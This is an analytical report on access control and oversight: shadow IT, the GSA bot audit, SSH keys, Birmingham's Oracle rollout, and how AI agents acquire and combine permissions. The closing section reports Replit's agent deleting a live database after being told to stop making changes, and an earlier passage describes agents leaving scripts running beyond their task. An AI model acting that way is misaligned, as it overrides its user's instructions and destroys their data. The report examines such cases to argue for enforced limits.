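Klotz and colleagues thought that a complete ban on shadow IT was not reasonable for most companies, because it would remove the benefits and discourage the employees who cared most about improving their work. They accepted that a ban might suit critical processes and heavily regulated businesses. Bans are also hard to enforce. Employees can find ways around technical monitoring, and Cisco reported unapproved cloud services even at organisations that blocked some internet traffic. A ban makes people less likely to mention what they use, so the company may know less about its software than before.

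An approved alternative lets employees do the same task legitimately. If a company pays for a good file-sharing service, it can manage the accounts, close them when people leave and read the logs. But each alternative covers only one need, and Cisco's average customer was using 46 storage services and 51 collaboration services. The company also has to supply the alternative before people settle on something else.

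Shared responsibility lets the business unit keep its system as long as the system is on the company's list. Klotz and colleagues describe a common division of work in which the IT department provides the platform, manages security risks and helps with implementation, while the business unit decides what the system should do and may build it. They call this "business-managed IT" when the unit works openly, and note that support from the IT department may encourage employees to reveal systems the department does not know about. Of the three approaches, this one gives a company the best chance of naming a responsible person for each system. It works badly if each side assumes the other is checking permissions.

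The evidence does not show conclusively which of these approaches works best. Of the 107 studies in the review, 63 were qualitative and only 16 were quantitative, so the case against bans rests largely on interviews and researchers' judgement. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a ban, counting the services on their networks each time.

### How a software bot gets its authority

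Clicking a consent prompt let an outside service read or change a company's data. Software bots went further by doing an employee's work inside the company's own systems. A bot can sign in to an application, copy figures from one form to another and send an email when it finishes. Bots are therefore the closest precedent for the authority delegated to an AI agent, although they follow fixed steps.

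A bot needs an account to sign in. It can use the login of the employee who runs it, which causes the same problems with permissions and logs as it would for the clerk's agent. Or the company can create a separate account for the bot, which keeps its actions separate in the log and allows narrower permissions. But companies usually close accounts when the personnel department reports that somebody has left, and there is no such report for a bot, so its account can stay open after the bot is no longer used. Security checks designed for people may not suit a bot either. If a system sends a code to the user's phone, someone has to decide how the bot will get past that step.

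Ownership of a bot is often divided. At the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the federal government, "bot developers" designed the bots and "bot custodians" ran them. The chief financial officer's office was responsible for building bots for most of the agency, while the IT office built its own. Other staff were responsible for the systems that the bots signed in to, so all of these people could reasonably claim to own part of a bot.

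When a bot's developer leaves, the bot usually keeps running. It may work for months until someone moves a field on a form, and then it stops or enters correct numbers in the wrong field. Whoever has to repair it needs documentation that the developer may not have written. The developer also needed access to the bot's systems and data to build it, and someone has to remember to remove that access when it is no longer needed once the bot is shut down.

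### The audit of the GSA's bots

The GSA started its bot programme in 2018, and by December 2022 it had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. The agency seemed well prepared to oversee them, with a central programme, a written security policy and named custodians. It had also founded a network through which federal agencies shared advice on bots. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), an audit by the GSA Office of Inspector General, reports how the agency's practice compared with its policy.

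The policy required three kinds of monitoring, and the programme had carried out none of them:

- Managers were supposed to set up automatic monitoring that would alert them if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it should. They never developed the ability to do this.
- Custodians were supposed to review their bots' activity logs every week. Nobody had given them access to the logs.
- The programme was supposed to review every bot's security and activities once a year before approving its continued use. It did not complete these reviews.

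Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, during the audit, the agency published a new version without any of the three. The managers may have been right, since reviewing the logs of 119 bots every week is a lot of work and might have found little. But they removed the requirements without first assessing which checks the bots needed.

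The auditors then picked 20 active bots and checked the security plans of the 16 systems those bots used. A security plan describes a system's protections and connections, and the bot policy required it to cover bots. None of the 16 plans met the policy's requirements on bots, and ten failed to list and authorise the non-human accounts that could sign in. Seven did not mention bots at all, so someone responsible for one of those systems could have read its plan without learning that a bot was changing its records. The auditors chose the bots by judgement, not at random, so the proportions may not apply to the agency's other systems, but the agency had only 21 major systems that bots used.

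When the agency learned of this problem, it changed the policy again, replacing the requirement to update the plans with "suggested actions". The bot programme's security managers told the auditors that updating other systems' plans was beyond their responsibilities and authority. They later agreed that the programme should at least track whether the updates happened.

The auditors' last finding was that the agency had been slow to remove access to its 24 retired bots. The agency had assigned 56 custodians to these bots, and its access rules gave it 14 days to deal with accounts that were no longer necessary. It missed that deadline for 55 of the 56 custodians. For almost ten months, seven custodians kept access to a retired bot that had handled personal data such as social security numbers. Eight still had access to a retired bot when the auditors checked. The programme's director said that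 the agency had not removed access for any of the 13 developers, and explained that nobody had considered how to retire a bot when they set up the programme.

The programme also kept poor records of access removals. Staff had requested them informally, and the programme could not produce documents confirming that three of the custodians had lost their access. In June 2023 it introduced a removal process with a 30-day limit, but this did not match the agency's 14-day rule, and the process did not cover developers.

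The agency's chief financial officer and chief information officer accepted all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the findings. They wrote that existing controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. They also argued that the 14-day rule required only that someone notify the account managers, and that promptly disabling the bots had reduced the risk from leftover access. A custodian can do little with a disabled bot, but the argument is less convincing for the systems behind the bots, because developers also kept their access to the data. The officials acknowledged that removal needed to improve and promised to restore the requirement on security plans.

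In April 2026 the GSA Office of Inspector General still listed four of the seven recommendations as open. The agency had yet to complete a full assessment of its bot policy, create a way to enforce it, or finish two reviews of the existing security plans. The recommendation to create a proper process for removing access was no longer on the list.

The audit shows that an organisation can know which bots it has and still be unable to say what they are allowed to do or what they have done. The GSA knew who its custodians were, but it lacked people with the time, access and authority to carry out the checks it had written down. The audit does not report that any bot caused damage or that anyone misused leftover access.

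Some agencies had trouble even counting their bots. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported 14 bots that saved 13,644 hours of work a year, but its inspector general found seven distinct bots that saved 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times. An inventory can therefore list too many systems as well as too few, especially when managers want to show progress. The GSA claimed that its bots saved more than 240,000 hours a year, but auditors reported in 2023 that it had no reliable evidence for the figure. The GSA Office of Inspector General concluded in its *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) that the agency had taken appropriate action.

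### How machine credentials accumulate

Software that signs in without a person present needs a machine credential, which is a password, key or token it can use by itself. OAuth tokens are one kind, and Secure Shell (SSH) keys are an older kind. SSH is a protocol that administrators use to log in to another computer and run commands on it. *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (Ylonen, Turner and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US standards agency NIST, explains how organisations lose track of SSH keys.

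Suppose an ERP server has to send a payment file to another server every night. An administrator generates a linked pair of keys, one private and one public. The private key, also called the identity key, stays on the ERP server. The administrator adds the public key to the list of authorised keys for an account on the other server. Each night the ERP server proves that it holds the private key and logs in with all of that account's permissions. People usually protect a private key with a passphrase, but no one is there at night to type it, so the key normally sits in an unencrypted file, and anyone who copies that file can log in too.

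Adding a key takes a few minutes and makes the transfer work, while removing one takes investigation, could break something, and has a benefit nobody notices. Ylonen and colleagues found that administrators and suppliers often set up such access during other projects, without formal approval or any plan for ending it. They write, without giving a source, that some large enterprises have hundreds of thousands or even millions of SSH keys for automated access, and that a sizeable share open administrator accounts. Two of the four authors worked for SSH Communications Security and Venafi, which sold products for managing keys, so these figures deserve some of the same caution as the counts of cloud services.

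Untracked keys can also defeat other controls. Many organisations make administrators log in through a system that records everything they do. An administrator who adds a new key to a server's list can later connect directly without being recorded. The extra key may remain for years because few organisations check the lists.

Keys also connect servers in chains. If an intruder takes over a server that holds keys to three others, and each of those holds keys to three more, the intruder can reach 12 more servers in two steps, assuming no overlap. Each administrator may have had a good reason to create a single link, but perhaps nobody looked at the whole chain. Besides being security risks, these links are also undocumented dependencies.

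### Finding, restricting and retiring the keys

Ylonen and colleagues considered a complete inventory of private keys infeasible, because a private key is small enough to store anywhere, even on paper. They recommended listing the authorised keys instead, because every server must keep those to recognise who may log in. Software can collect the lists from all servers, and staff can then match each entry to an owner, a purpose and an approval. An entry without an approval may belong to a forgotten process or give an intruder a way back in.

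SSH lets an administrator limit which commands an authorised key can run and which network addresses it works from. In the payment example, the key could be allowed only to deliver one kind of file from the ERP server, and a thief who copied it to another computer could not use it there. These restrictions suit automated tasks particularly well because the task is the same every night. Ylonen and colleagues also advise moving the lists of authorised keys to a place where ordinary users cannot change them, so that nobody can add a key without approval.

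Before retiring keys, organisations should watch their logs to see which ones are in use, usually for six to 12 months, and test their disaster recovery systems during that time. A key that looks abandoned may belong to a process that runs once a year or only in an emergency. Staff then ask the owners about unused keys, remove the ones that nobody can justify, and replace the rest in case someone has copied them. The report warns against letting software remove unapproved keys automatically, since this could cut off something critical.

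After this clean-up, every new key should have a request, an approval, a record of its use, a regular review and an end date or event. The GSA lacked a similar process for its retired bots. Running the process by hand also takes a lot of staff time, and some organisations already spent years of staff time annually just on setting up keys.

A company can apply the same method to OAuth tokens by checking which services its email provider lets in. It owns the servers where it looks for SSH keys and can scan them all, but each cloud supplier keeps its own list of tokens and decides how much of it customers can see. A company with hundreds of cloud services may therefore have to check many separate lists, including some at suppliers it doesn't know it uses.

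## ERP rollouts that weakened controls, 2018 to 2026

An organisation can also lose control of a system that everyone knows about, such as an ERP system, which has a budget, a steering committee and a launch date. Morris found fewer reported weaknesses at companies with established ERP systems, but controls can weaken in the months after a changeover. Birmingham City Council in England switched systems in April 2022 and could not properly control its finances for more than two years.

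### Birmingham replaces SAP

Computer Weekly's *Auditor* summarises a 66-page report, issued in February 2025 by the council's auditor, Grant Thornton, on the council's move from SAP's software to Oracle's. The council serves more than 1.1 million people. It had used SAP since the late 1990s and had customised it over the years to fit its own processes. SAP planned to stop supporting that version, so in July 2019 the council chose Oracle Fusion, a cloud-based ERP system, to replace it. Insight would install the new system with a specialist firm, Evosys. A month later the council ended its contract with Capita, which ran SAP for it, and took on more than 300 Capita staff, most of whom were not Oracle specialists.

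In its 2019 plan, the council estimated the cost at about £20 million and expected savings of £26.9 million. It also adopted a rule, "adopt, not adapt", which meant using Oracle's software as built and changing its own processes to fit. It then customised the software anyway. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) notes that one of the custom parts was the bank reconciliation tool, which matches the council's books against its bank statements.

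### The warnings before launch

The council first aimed to launch in December 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. By March 2021 it had doubled the budget to £39 million and cut the expected savings to £10.9 million. A review led by the accounting firm Ernst & Young called for changes to how the council governed the project. Because of the delay, the council also had to move its old SAP system to newer hardware to keep it running, according to Computer Weekly's *Birmingham*.

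Officials received a "red" warning that launching could cause late payments, uncollected debts and wrong accounts. The council froze the design only two weeks before the launch. Mark Stocks, who led the auditor's work, later told councillors that nobody had tested four core parts of the system: the main ledger, the bills the council pays, the money others owe it, and bank reconciliation. According to Novaknown, the steering committee approved the launch without assessing the test results or the financial impact.

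Senior people could easily miss the warnings about Birmingham City Council's Oracle project. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* reports that the auditor, Grant Thornton, found that project leaders preferred an optimistic account and left the risks in the detail of their reports. The suppliers raised no alarm either. The suppliers and the council's senior officers wanted to avoid further delay and protect their reputations, which Grant Thornton thought had probably made people reluctant to challenge the plan.

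The system went live on 11 April 2022. Brackley and Leaver, accounting researchers at the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab, state that the council did no dummy run and no parallel testing, in which the old and new systems process the same transactions so that staff can compare the results. *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024) cites reports to the council's audit committee for this.

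### Payments the council could not match

When a resident pays council tax, the reconciliation tool should match the payment on the bank statement to the resident's account and mark the debt as paid. If the match fails, the council has the money but its books still show the debt. The council then can't tell which residents still owe money, and if it chases everyone its books list as owing, it will chase people who have already paid.

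Birmingham City Council could not trace tens of thousands of cash transactions to its accounts. These included local taxes, payments to suppliers and school budgets. The Audit Reform Lab counted a backlog of 70,000 errors. By September 2023 staff had reduced it to just over 9,000, with a net value of more than £73 million. The gross value could be higher, because unmatched receipts and unmatched payments cancel out in the net figure.

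Because the financial records were unreliable, managers could not track their spending. The auditor reported in January 2024 that the council's departments had received no budget monitoring reports in that financial year or the one before.

### Eighteen months without an audit trail

An audit trail records who changed what in a system and when. Clark (2024), a journalist at The Register, reported that the council could not provide an audit trail or detect fraud for 18 months. Brackley and Leaver write that the system's "audit trail functionality" was missing at launch, but they don't name a particular Oracle setting. Novaknown describes the trails as switched off.

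The bank's records would still show that a payment had left and where it went. But if someone had changed a supplier's bank details in the summer of 2022, the council would have had no record of who did it. Turning on logging later would not recover that information, because a log records only what happens while it is running.

The problem was more serious because the council had also set up Oracle without segregation of duties and without the necessary checks on people who posted accounting entries. The system would not have recorded who took advantage of these gaps. This doesn't mean anyone stole money, but the lack of proven fraud is weak reassurance because the council lacked the records an investigator would use to prove it.

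Councillors were supposed to oversee all of this but learned little about it. In October 2022 officers told the audit committee that they expected to deal with the remaining problems over the next few months. In April 2023 councillors asked about control failures in Oracle. The reply, as Brackley and Leaver quote it, was that certain practices from SAP were not continuing in the new system. This may have been true, but it did not mention the audit trail. The committee received no detailed account until May 2023, 13 months after the launch.

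The council could therefore have easily answered the first of the four questions about oversight, since everybody knew the system existed, but it could not reliably say what people had done in it.

### The cost and the second launch

The council eventually gave up on repairing the first version and started again with a more standard one. Published cost figures vary widely, mostly because they cover different periods and different kinds of loss.

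| Date | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | £20 million | Original budget |
| March 2021 | £39 million | Revised budget before the first launch |
| February 2024 | £131 million | Expected spending on the system to April 2026 |
| 2024 | £216.5 million | The £131 million, plus lost savings and weaker tax collection, as estimated by Brackley and Leaver |
| January 2026 | £144.4 million | Forecast spending to 2027/28 |
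| November 2026 | £128.1 million | Spending on both attempts |

The £128.1 million is 6.4 times the original budget, even though the council left schools out of the second version. If the January forecast is right, the council still has about £16 million to spend.

The rebuilt system went live in August 2026. Novaknown reports that in November the programme's director told the audit committee that the system had no "showstopper" faults. This is encouraging, but it is an early verdict from the person running the project, and six months after the first launch the committee had also heard that things were under control. An auditor's test of the new reconciliation, permissions and audit trail would be much stronger evidence.

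The public also has only part of the explanation for the first failure. Grant Thornton put its findings on the suppliers in a separate report, which the council can withhold because it may be relevant to legal action.

### The dispute over the council's bankruptcy

In September 2023 the council's finance director issued a section 114 notice, a formal declaration that a council cannot balance its budget or lacks the reserves to cover its costs. People often call this bankruptcy, although the council kept paying its staff and creditors. The notice gave a possible £760 million bill for equal pay claims as the main reason and did not mention Oracle. The claims alleged that the council had paid some women less than men for comparable work.

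Brackley and Leaver argue that it should have. Oracle was costing the council cash, while the equal pay figure was an unaudited estimate of claims it had yet to pay. They attribute the council's deficits to Oracle, rising demand for services and inflation. They note that the council drew £336.2 million from its reserves in 2022/23, after a deficit of about £3 million the year before, and infer that very large Oracle costs were part of the reason.

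Grant Thornton (2024) replied that it was wrong to blame Oracle solely or even mainly. The system had cost about £100 million more than planned, about a twelfth of the £1.2 billion in financial support the council needed. The firm added that Brackley and Leaver had used only public documents, and that the trade unions that commissioned their report had an interest in the equal pay claims.

Both arguments have problems. About two-thirds of that £1.2 billion was for equal pay, and none was for the Oracle overspend, so the comparison does not directly answer a claim about the annual budget. On the other side, the council had spent £86 million on Oracle by February 2024, about a quarter of what it took from its reserves in 2022/23 alone. Brackley and Leaver suggest that the recorded Oracle costs may be too low. They also count £69 million of abandoned savings as a cost of Oracle, because managers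 could not monitor their budgets, but some of those savings might have failed anyway. The commissioners whom the government appointed to oversee Birmingham City Council blamed unrealistic budget assumptions, among other things, and thought that Oracle explained a "relatively small proportion" of the 2024/25 gap.

Neither side is neutral, since Brackley and Leaver's report also questioned Grant Thornton's audit work. Oracle was probably a serious cause of the council's financial trouble but not the main one. The dispute does not affect the findings about the system, many of which Brackley and Leaver took from Grant Thornton. The commissioners played down Oracle's share of the deficit but still called the Oracle project very badly managed.

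### Revlon's factory and its controls

The American cosmetics company Revlon launched a new SAP system in February 2018, and its factory in Oxford, North Carolina, then had trouble supplying customers. Happi (2019), a trade magazine, reports that the disruption reduced that year's net sales by about $64 million, roughly half of the total fall in sales. Fixing the disruption cost $54 million, according to FashionNetwork (2019).

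Revlon also had a problem with its accounting controls. Revlon's *Operating Income Growth Continued in the Fourth Quarter* (2019) states that the company needed more time to finish assessing them and expected to disclose a material weakness as of the end of 2018, more than ten months after the new system launched. The weakness was mainly due to a "lack of design and maintenance of effective controls" connected with the system.

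Revlon did not expect to change the results it had announced (24/7 Wall St., 2019). Birmingham's loss of control was much worse, because it could not produce accounts that an auditor could check. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required Revlon to disclose its weakness, while Birmingham's councillors had to keep asking about the council's problems.

### Audits of the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, shows that an organisation can have the same control weaknesses for years without a disastrous software launch. DoD OIG's *Independent Auditor's Reports on the DoD FY 2025 Financial Statements* (2025) gives the result of the department's eighth annual full audit. The inspector general's auditors issued a disclaimer of opinion, meaning they could not get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were right.

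Auditors reported 26 material weaknesses at the Department of Defense. The department's summary lists access controls, segregation of duties, security management and configuration management (control over changes to systems) as separate weaknesses. All four were on the list at both the start and end of the year, as was the modernisation of the department's financial systems, which might be expected to fix some of the others. In an overview of the previous year's audit, the inspector general attributed the weaknesses to managers' inability to design and implement proper controls (DoD OIG's *Part 2. Understanding the Results of the Audit* (2025)).

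These counts are crude. The department has nearly 30 separately audited components, but a weakness in access controls counts as one whether it affects two systems or two hundred, so the department could fix the weakness in most of its systems without changing the total. GAO found the department's central list of systems unreliable in 1997, and if the list still has gaps, the audits may also miss some systems.

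### Old checks stop before new ones work

Birmingham and Revlon both lost control during a changeover, and at Birmingham it is fairly clear how. On the day an organisation switches systems, the old system's permissions, automatic checks and log stop applying to new transactions, as does much of what staff know about spotting errors. Brackley and Leaver write that many of Birmingham council's internal processes, and the unwritten knowledge behind its financial reports, broke down after the switch. For a time the council had neither the old checks nor the new ones. The new reconciliation tool did not work, the new audit trail was not running, and Grant Thornton found that users were unprepared for the system.

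Revlon's disclosure fits this pattern but gives less detail. Revlon disclosed that the new system lacked effective controls, but not what controls the old system had or when they stopped. The Department of Defense is weaker evidence still, because its auditors describe long-standing problems rather than the effects of a particular change of systems.

Organisations can launch a system with missing controls because the gaps rarely interrupt work. Everyone knows by the end of the month if a new system fails to pay staff, but people can keep working normally if it fails to record who changed a bank account number, and may even find the system more convenient. In April 2023 councillors heard that Oracle was "already delivering" payroll and supplier payments. An organisation that decides to launch based on whether people can do their jobs will tend to overlook whether anyone can check what they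 did.

The obvious remedy is to keep the old checks until the new ones have worked on real transactions. One way is to run both systems in parallel, which is expensive. At Birmingham, SAP had cost about £5.1 million a year to run. After the switch, the council was spending about £500,000 a month on manual workarounds, or £6 million a year. Another year of SAP might therefore have cost less than a year of workarounds, before counting the potentially considerable staff time needed to enter everything twice. Double entry also creates mistakes, as it did at Alstom. A short trial at Birmingham using a sample of payments would have been cheaper than a parallel run, and would probably have revealed that the reconciliation tool did not work.

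### The rollouts nobody investigates

Birmingham and Revlon are well documented because they failed, so they show that a changeover can remove controls but not how often this happens. East Sussex County Council has also been introducing Oracle, and its *Audit Committee Oracle Subgroup* (2026) records an official's report that the first set of modules was live and that the finance team had received them well. Launches like this don't prompt long investigations, and a satisfied finance team doesn't prove that the permissions and logs are sound. Some apparently successful rollouts may therefore have control problems that nobody has found.

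Studying only failed rollouts can also lead us to blame the wrong cause. Birmingham council had used a customised version of SAP for more than 20 years, yet many accounts of its failed Oracle rollout emphasise that it customised Oracle. Even if four in five failed rollouts involved heavy customisation, we would need to know the share among successful ones to judge whether customisation made failure more likely. Birmingham's history suggests that launching customised software without testing it was more dangerous than customising it.

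A fairer study would start with every organisation that planned a changeover in a given year, and compare auditors' findings before the launch with those a year later. For listed American companies, annual reports on internal control already contain much of the material, so researchers would mainly need to add the launch dates.

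## How teams give agents authority, 2023 to 2026

A team can connect an agent to its organisation's finance system in an afternoon, often by reusing a login or token that somebody already has, whereas replacing that system usually involves years of planning and a set launch date.

### From chat to action

In early 2023, the clerk in the accounts team could have pasted a supplier's email into ChatGPT, asked for the invoice details and copied the answer into the finance system. ChatGPT had no permissions in the company's systems, so the records changed only when the clerk entered the details.

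OpenAI started to remove the copying step in March 2023, when it introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. In June it added a feature called function calling. A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as "find supplier" or "update bank details", and the inputs each one needs. When the model's output names a function and fills in the inputs, the developer's program runs it and returns the result. The model still only produces text, but a program now acts on some of it. Adding a function that changes records takes a developer little more work than adding one that looks them up.

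By mid-2025 some agents could work for hours. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had written code for nearly seven hours on its own. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company released an office suite in June 2025 whose agents produced documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. Individuals could sign up for it themselves.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report on evaluating agents, points out that people can ignore or correct a chatbot's text, but an agent's action may already have changed a record or created an obligation.

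### Four ways to get permission

Finance systems, mailboxes and databases control access by checking an account or a token, so an agent needs one or the other. If a clerk's agent changes a supplier's bank account number, the name in the log depends on how the agent got its access.

The quickest method is to run the agent under its user's account. A clerk, for example, signs in to the finance system, and the agent works in the same browser session or with the same saved password. The system applies the clerk's roles and logs every action under the clerk's name, so the log does not separate the agent's changes from the clerk's. One advantage is that closing the clerk's account also cuts off the agent. But Sure argues that companies cannot treat a user's access and an agent's access as interchangeable.

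A second method is a shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person and so keeps working after the clerk leaves. An administrator creates an account such as "AP-automation", gives it some roles and stores its password where the agent can read it. Other teams then use the same account for a nightly report and a second agent, because requesting a new one takes longer. Each team asks for the permissions it needs, and the account accumulates all of them. The log shows that "AP-automation" changed a bank account number, but not which program made the change or who asked for it. A trainee who isn't allowed to change bank details may be able to ask the agent to do it.

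The agent can also hold an access token, as the invoice service did after the clerk clicked "Allow". Google issues these tokens to a particular app, which stores them on its own servers for later use (Agarwal, 2026, *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*). Depending on the service, the log may name the clerk, the app, or an account created for the connection. After attackers stole tokens from a chatbot called Drift in August 2025, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, told companies to search their logs for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". A thief using a stolen token can appear under the same name as the app, so an investigator has to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or a very large export.

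Finally, the company can give the agent its own identity. Someone registers the agent as a separate account, names an owner, assigns it roles and issues credentials that expire. The log then shows that the supplier-update agent changed the number, and the company can shut off that agent without affecting anyone else. The log shows who the agent was working for only if it has a field for a second name, so Booth and colleagues want to link each agent to a particular user. This method takes the most work because the other three can reuse something that already exists.

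One agent may use several of these methods at once. It could have its own identity on the platform where it runs, the clerk's token for the mailbox, and a shared account for the finance system. An investigator tracing a payment from the email to the bank would then find the same agent under three names.

### Connectors

An agent reaches other systems through connectors, programs that turn its requests into a form each system accepts. Developers once had to write many of these separately, so ten agents and twenty systems might need 200 connectors. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. If every agent and system supports it, developers need to add it only 30 times, once for each agent and once for each system.

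The program that offers a system's functions to agents is called an MCP server. If the accounts team uses one for its finance system, a change of bank details works like this:

1. The agent's software asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
3. The agent's software passes the list to the model along with the clerk's request.
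4. The model chooses the tool for changing bank details and fills in the supplier and the new account number.
5. The server signs in to the finance system, makes the change and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step.

The clerk's original limits can stop applying at the fifth step. If the server signs in with its own account, the finance system applies that account's limits and logs that account's name. If the account can edit every supplier, anyone whose agent can reach the server may be able to do the same. In a more careful design, the server gets a separate token for each user, so the finance system still applies the clerk's limits. Otherwise, the server has to check who is asking and keep its own log, which somebody has to match against the finance system's log.

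A server's list of tools can also grow. Suppose the IT department approves a connection in January, when the server can only look up suppliers, and in March the server's operator adds a tool for editing supplier records. The agent may get the new tool the next time it fetches the list, unless its software requires fresh approval.

Employees can run MCP servers on their own computers, with the credentials stored in a settings file. Anyone who copies that file may be able to use the credentials, as with an unencrypted SSH key.

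### Agents that pass tasks to other agents

An agent may give part of its task to another agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a chain in which a person instructs a planning agent, the planning agent instructs a second agent to carry out the plan, and the second agent uses a tool that calls a third agent. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, argues that existing permission systems reduce this chain to one member, typically the most recent caller.

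Suppose the clerk asks the accounts agent to deal with an overdue invoice, and the accounts agent passes the job to an agent run by the treasury department. The three have different permissions:

| Member of the chain | View suppliers | Create a supplier | Change bank details | Release a payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accounts agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
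| Treasury agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If the finance system checks only the treasury agent's permissions, the clerk's request can lead to a payment that the clerk has no permission to release. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program has more authority than its user and the user's request causes it to misuse that authority. The user may not intend this, as when the clerk only wants the invoice dealt with.

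Tallam proposes limiting the authority at the end of the chain to the permissions that all three members hold. In this example, the shared permissions are viewing suppliers and changing bank details, so the treasury agent could not release the payment. The permissions can expire, and a cryptographic link ties them to the chain.

Tallam built the core of such a system. It narrowed the permissions correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision, so speed should not be an obstacle. But Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents. A company would also have to get every system in the chain, including some that belong to other companies, to pass on the record of who made the request.

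The rule can also be too strict. An employee who asks a personnel agent for a payslip has no access to the payroll database, and the agent is useful because it has that access. Under a strict version of the rule, the agent would have to refuse. The company could avoid this by giving every employee narrow permission to read their own payslip, but it would have to define many such permissions in advance.

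Checking the chain can also miss harmful sequences of actions. An agent and everyone in its chain may have permission both to read confidential contracts and to email suppliers, but the harm comes from doing one after the other. Tallam therefore proposes that the system record what an agent reads and, once the agent has opened something confidential, block it from sending information outside the company for the rest of the session.

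### A forbidden pair inside one agent

In the accounts team, the clerk's agent can change bank details, and the manager releases payments on Thursdays. Suppose the company pays suppliers through its bank's website. The manager gets tired of approving dozens of small invoices and connects the agent to the website with a token that lets it release payments below £500.

The agent can now change a supplier's bank details with the clerk's permission and pay that supplier with the manager's. Companies check whether any one person holds both permissions to keep these duties separate, but that check would find nothing here, even if it combined each person's permissions across both systems. The clerk cannot release payments, the manager cannot change supplier records, and the two accounts belong to two people. The company can find the conflict only if it lists the credentials that each agent holds.

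If a fraudulent email asks for payments to go to a new account, the agent can now change the record and send £480 there before anyone at the company checks. The limit applies to each payment, so four such emails could cost the company £1,920.

Sure calls the larger problem "uncontrolled composition". An agent combines identities, policies, retrieved documents and tools that may each be valid alone but conflict together. In one of Sure's examples, a procurement agent finds the right supplier but acts under the wrong delegated authority.

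The number of combinations grows quickly as a team adds connectors. An agent with five connectors and 20 permissions through each has 100 permissions, which form 4,950 pairs. Only 950 of these are within a single system, so a company that checks each system separately would miss the other 4,000, or 81%. Most of them will be harmless, but separate checks would also miss the forbidden pair in the accounts team.

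The company could split the work between two agents, one for supplier records and one for payments, but the payments agent, or the system it uses, would have to check something that the records agent cannot change, such as a list of bank accounts that a person has confirmed by telephone. Otherwise, the payments agent could pay whatever the records agent requests. Sure recommends holding the action itself. A finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the system should not send the instruction until the payment has the required approval.

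### What agents do that fixed bots did not

The General Services Administration's bots also signed in to live systems, but each bot repeated steps that its developer had written. When a bot's account could delete suppliers but its script never did, the extra permission was a risk mainly if someone stole the account or changed the script. The same permission is a more immediate risk with an agent, which might delete a supplier that it had wrongly classified as a duplicate.

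In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that companies have long had a gap between authority on paper and authority in practice, and that human judgement made up for it but agents remove that judgement. Alstom's junior purchasing staff, for example, usually ordered far less than their spending limits allowed. An agent instructed to keep the shelves full might not stop where they did. Shariff proposes ways to measure the gap but has not yet tried them in a company, so the argument is still untested.

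Agents can also create tools. Suppose the accounts agent has access to a command line, writes a script to compare invoices with delivery records, and schedules it to run every night. The company now has a software bot that keeps running after the agent's task ends, using whatever credential the agent gave it. Nobody has added the script to the inventory, though the agent might be listed there. If its permissions allow, an agent can also install a connector or start other agents.

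Some of those agents may exist for only one task. If the accounts agent starts a temporary helper for each invoice, and the team receives 60 invoices a day, the agent will start 15,000 helpers in a year of 250 working days. A quarterly access review would find almost none of them because each lasts only a few minutes. The company would do better to list the template that the helpers come from, who may start them and the limits on what they may do.

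Short-lived helpers can also be easier to oversee. If each helper has its own credential that expires when the task ends, nobody has to remember to remove it. This avoids the problem with the General Services Administration's retired bots, whose credentials should have been removed but were not. The benefit disappears if all the helpers share one permanent service account.

### The case for extending existing tools

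A security engineer might reply that companies already have the tools to control agents, because they have managed accounts used by software for decades. They can restrict an SSH key to one command or an OAuth token to reading mail, and the receiving system will refuse anything else, whether the request comes from a person, a bot or an agent. Because the system enforces the limit, nobody needs to predict what the agent will choose to do.

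This is a strong argument, and Tallam accepts much of it, despite writing that the existing tools "do not extend" because they evaluate one request at a time, for one user or program, with a yes or no answer and no record of earlier requests. Tallam's design still uses those tools. Systems like Zanzibar, which Google uses to manage permissions, would supply each user's basic permissions, and existing policy software would evaluate individual requests. A new layer would record the chain of delegation and the session's history. Tallam also traces the idea of narrowing authority at each step to earlier work, including a credential called a macaroon, whose holder can add restrictions but never remove them.

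A 2020 addition to the OAuth standard lets a token name both a person and the software acting for that person, and also list earlier actors in the chain of delegation. A log could therefore record the whole chain. But under the standard, systems must ignore those earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the list is more useful for investigating an action afterward than for preventing it.

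Existing tools could give the accounts team a separate account for the agent, a narrower role and a log that names the agent. These would be large improvements, but the team would still need a further check to discover that the agent also holds the manager's token for the bank.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform creates software from plain-language descriptions. The agent then deleted the application's live database. SaaStr reports the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

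Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, and eleven of his warnings were in capital letters. The agent could still change the live database, and the warnings were only part of the text the model processed, so stopping the changes depended entirely on the model following them. If the agent's permissions had excluded those changes, another program would have blocked them.

SaaStr knew that the agent existed and who was using it, but not what it could do. This was the permissions question, one of the four about oversight. The team had never considered that the version they were developing and the live version shared a database.

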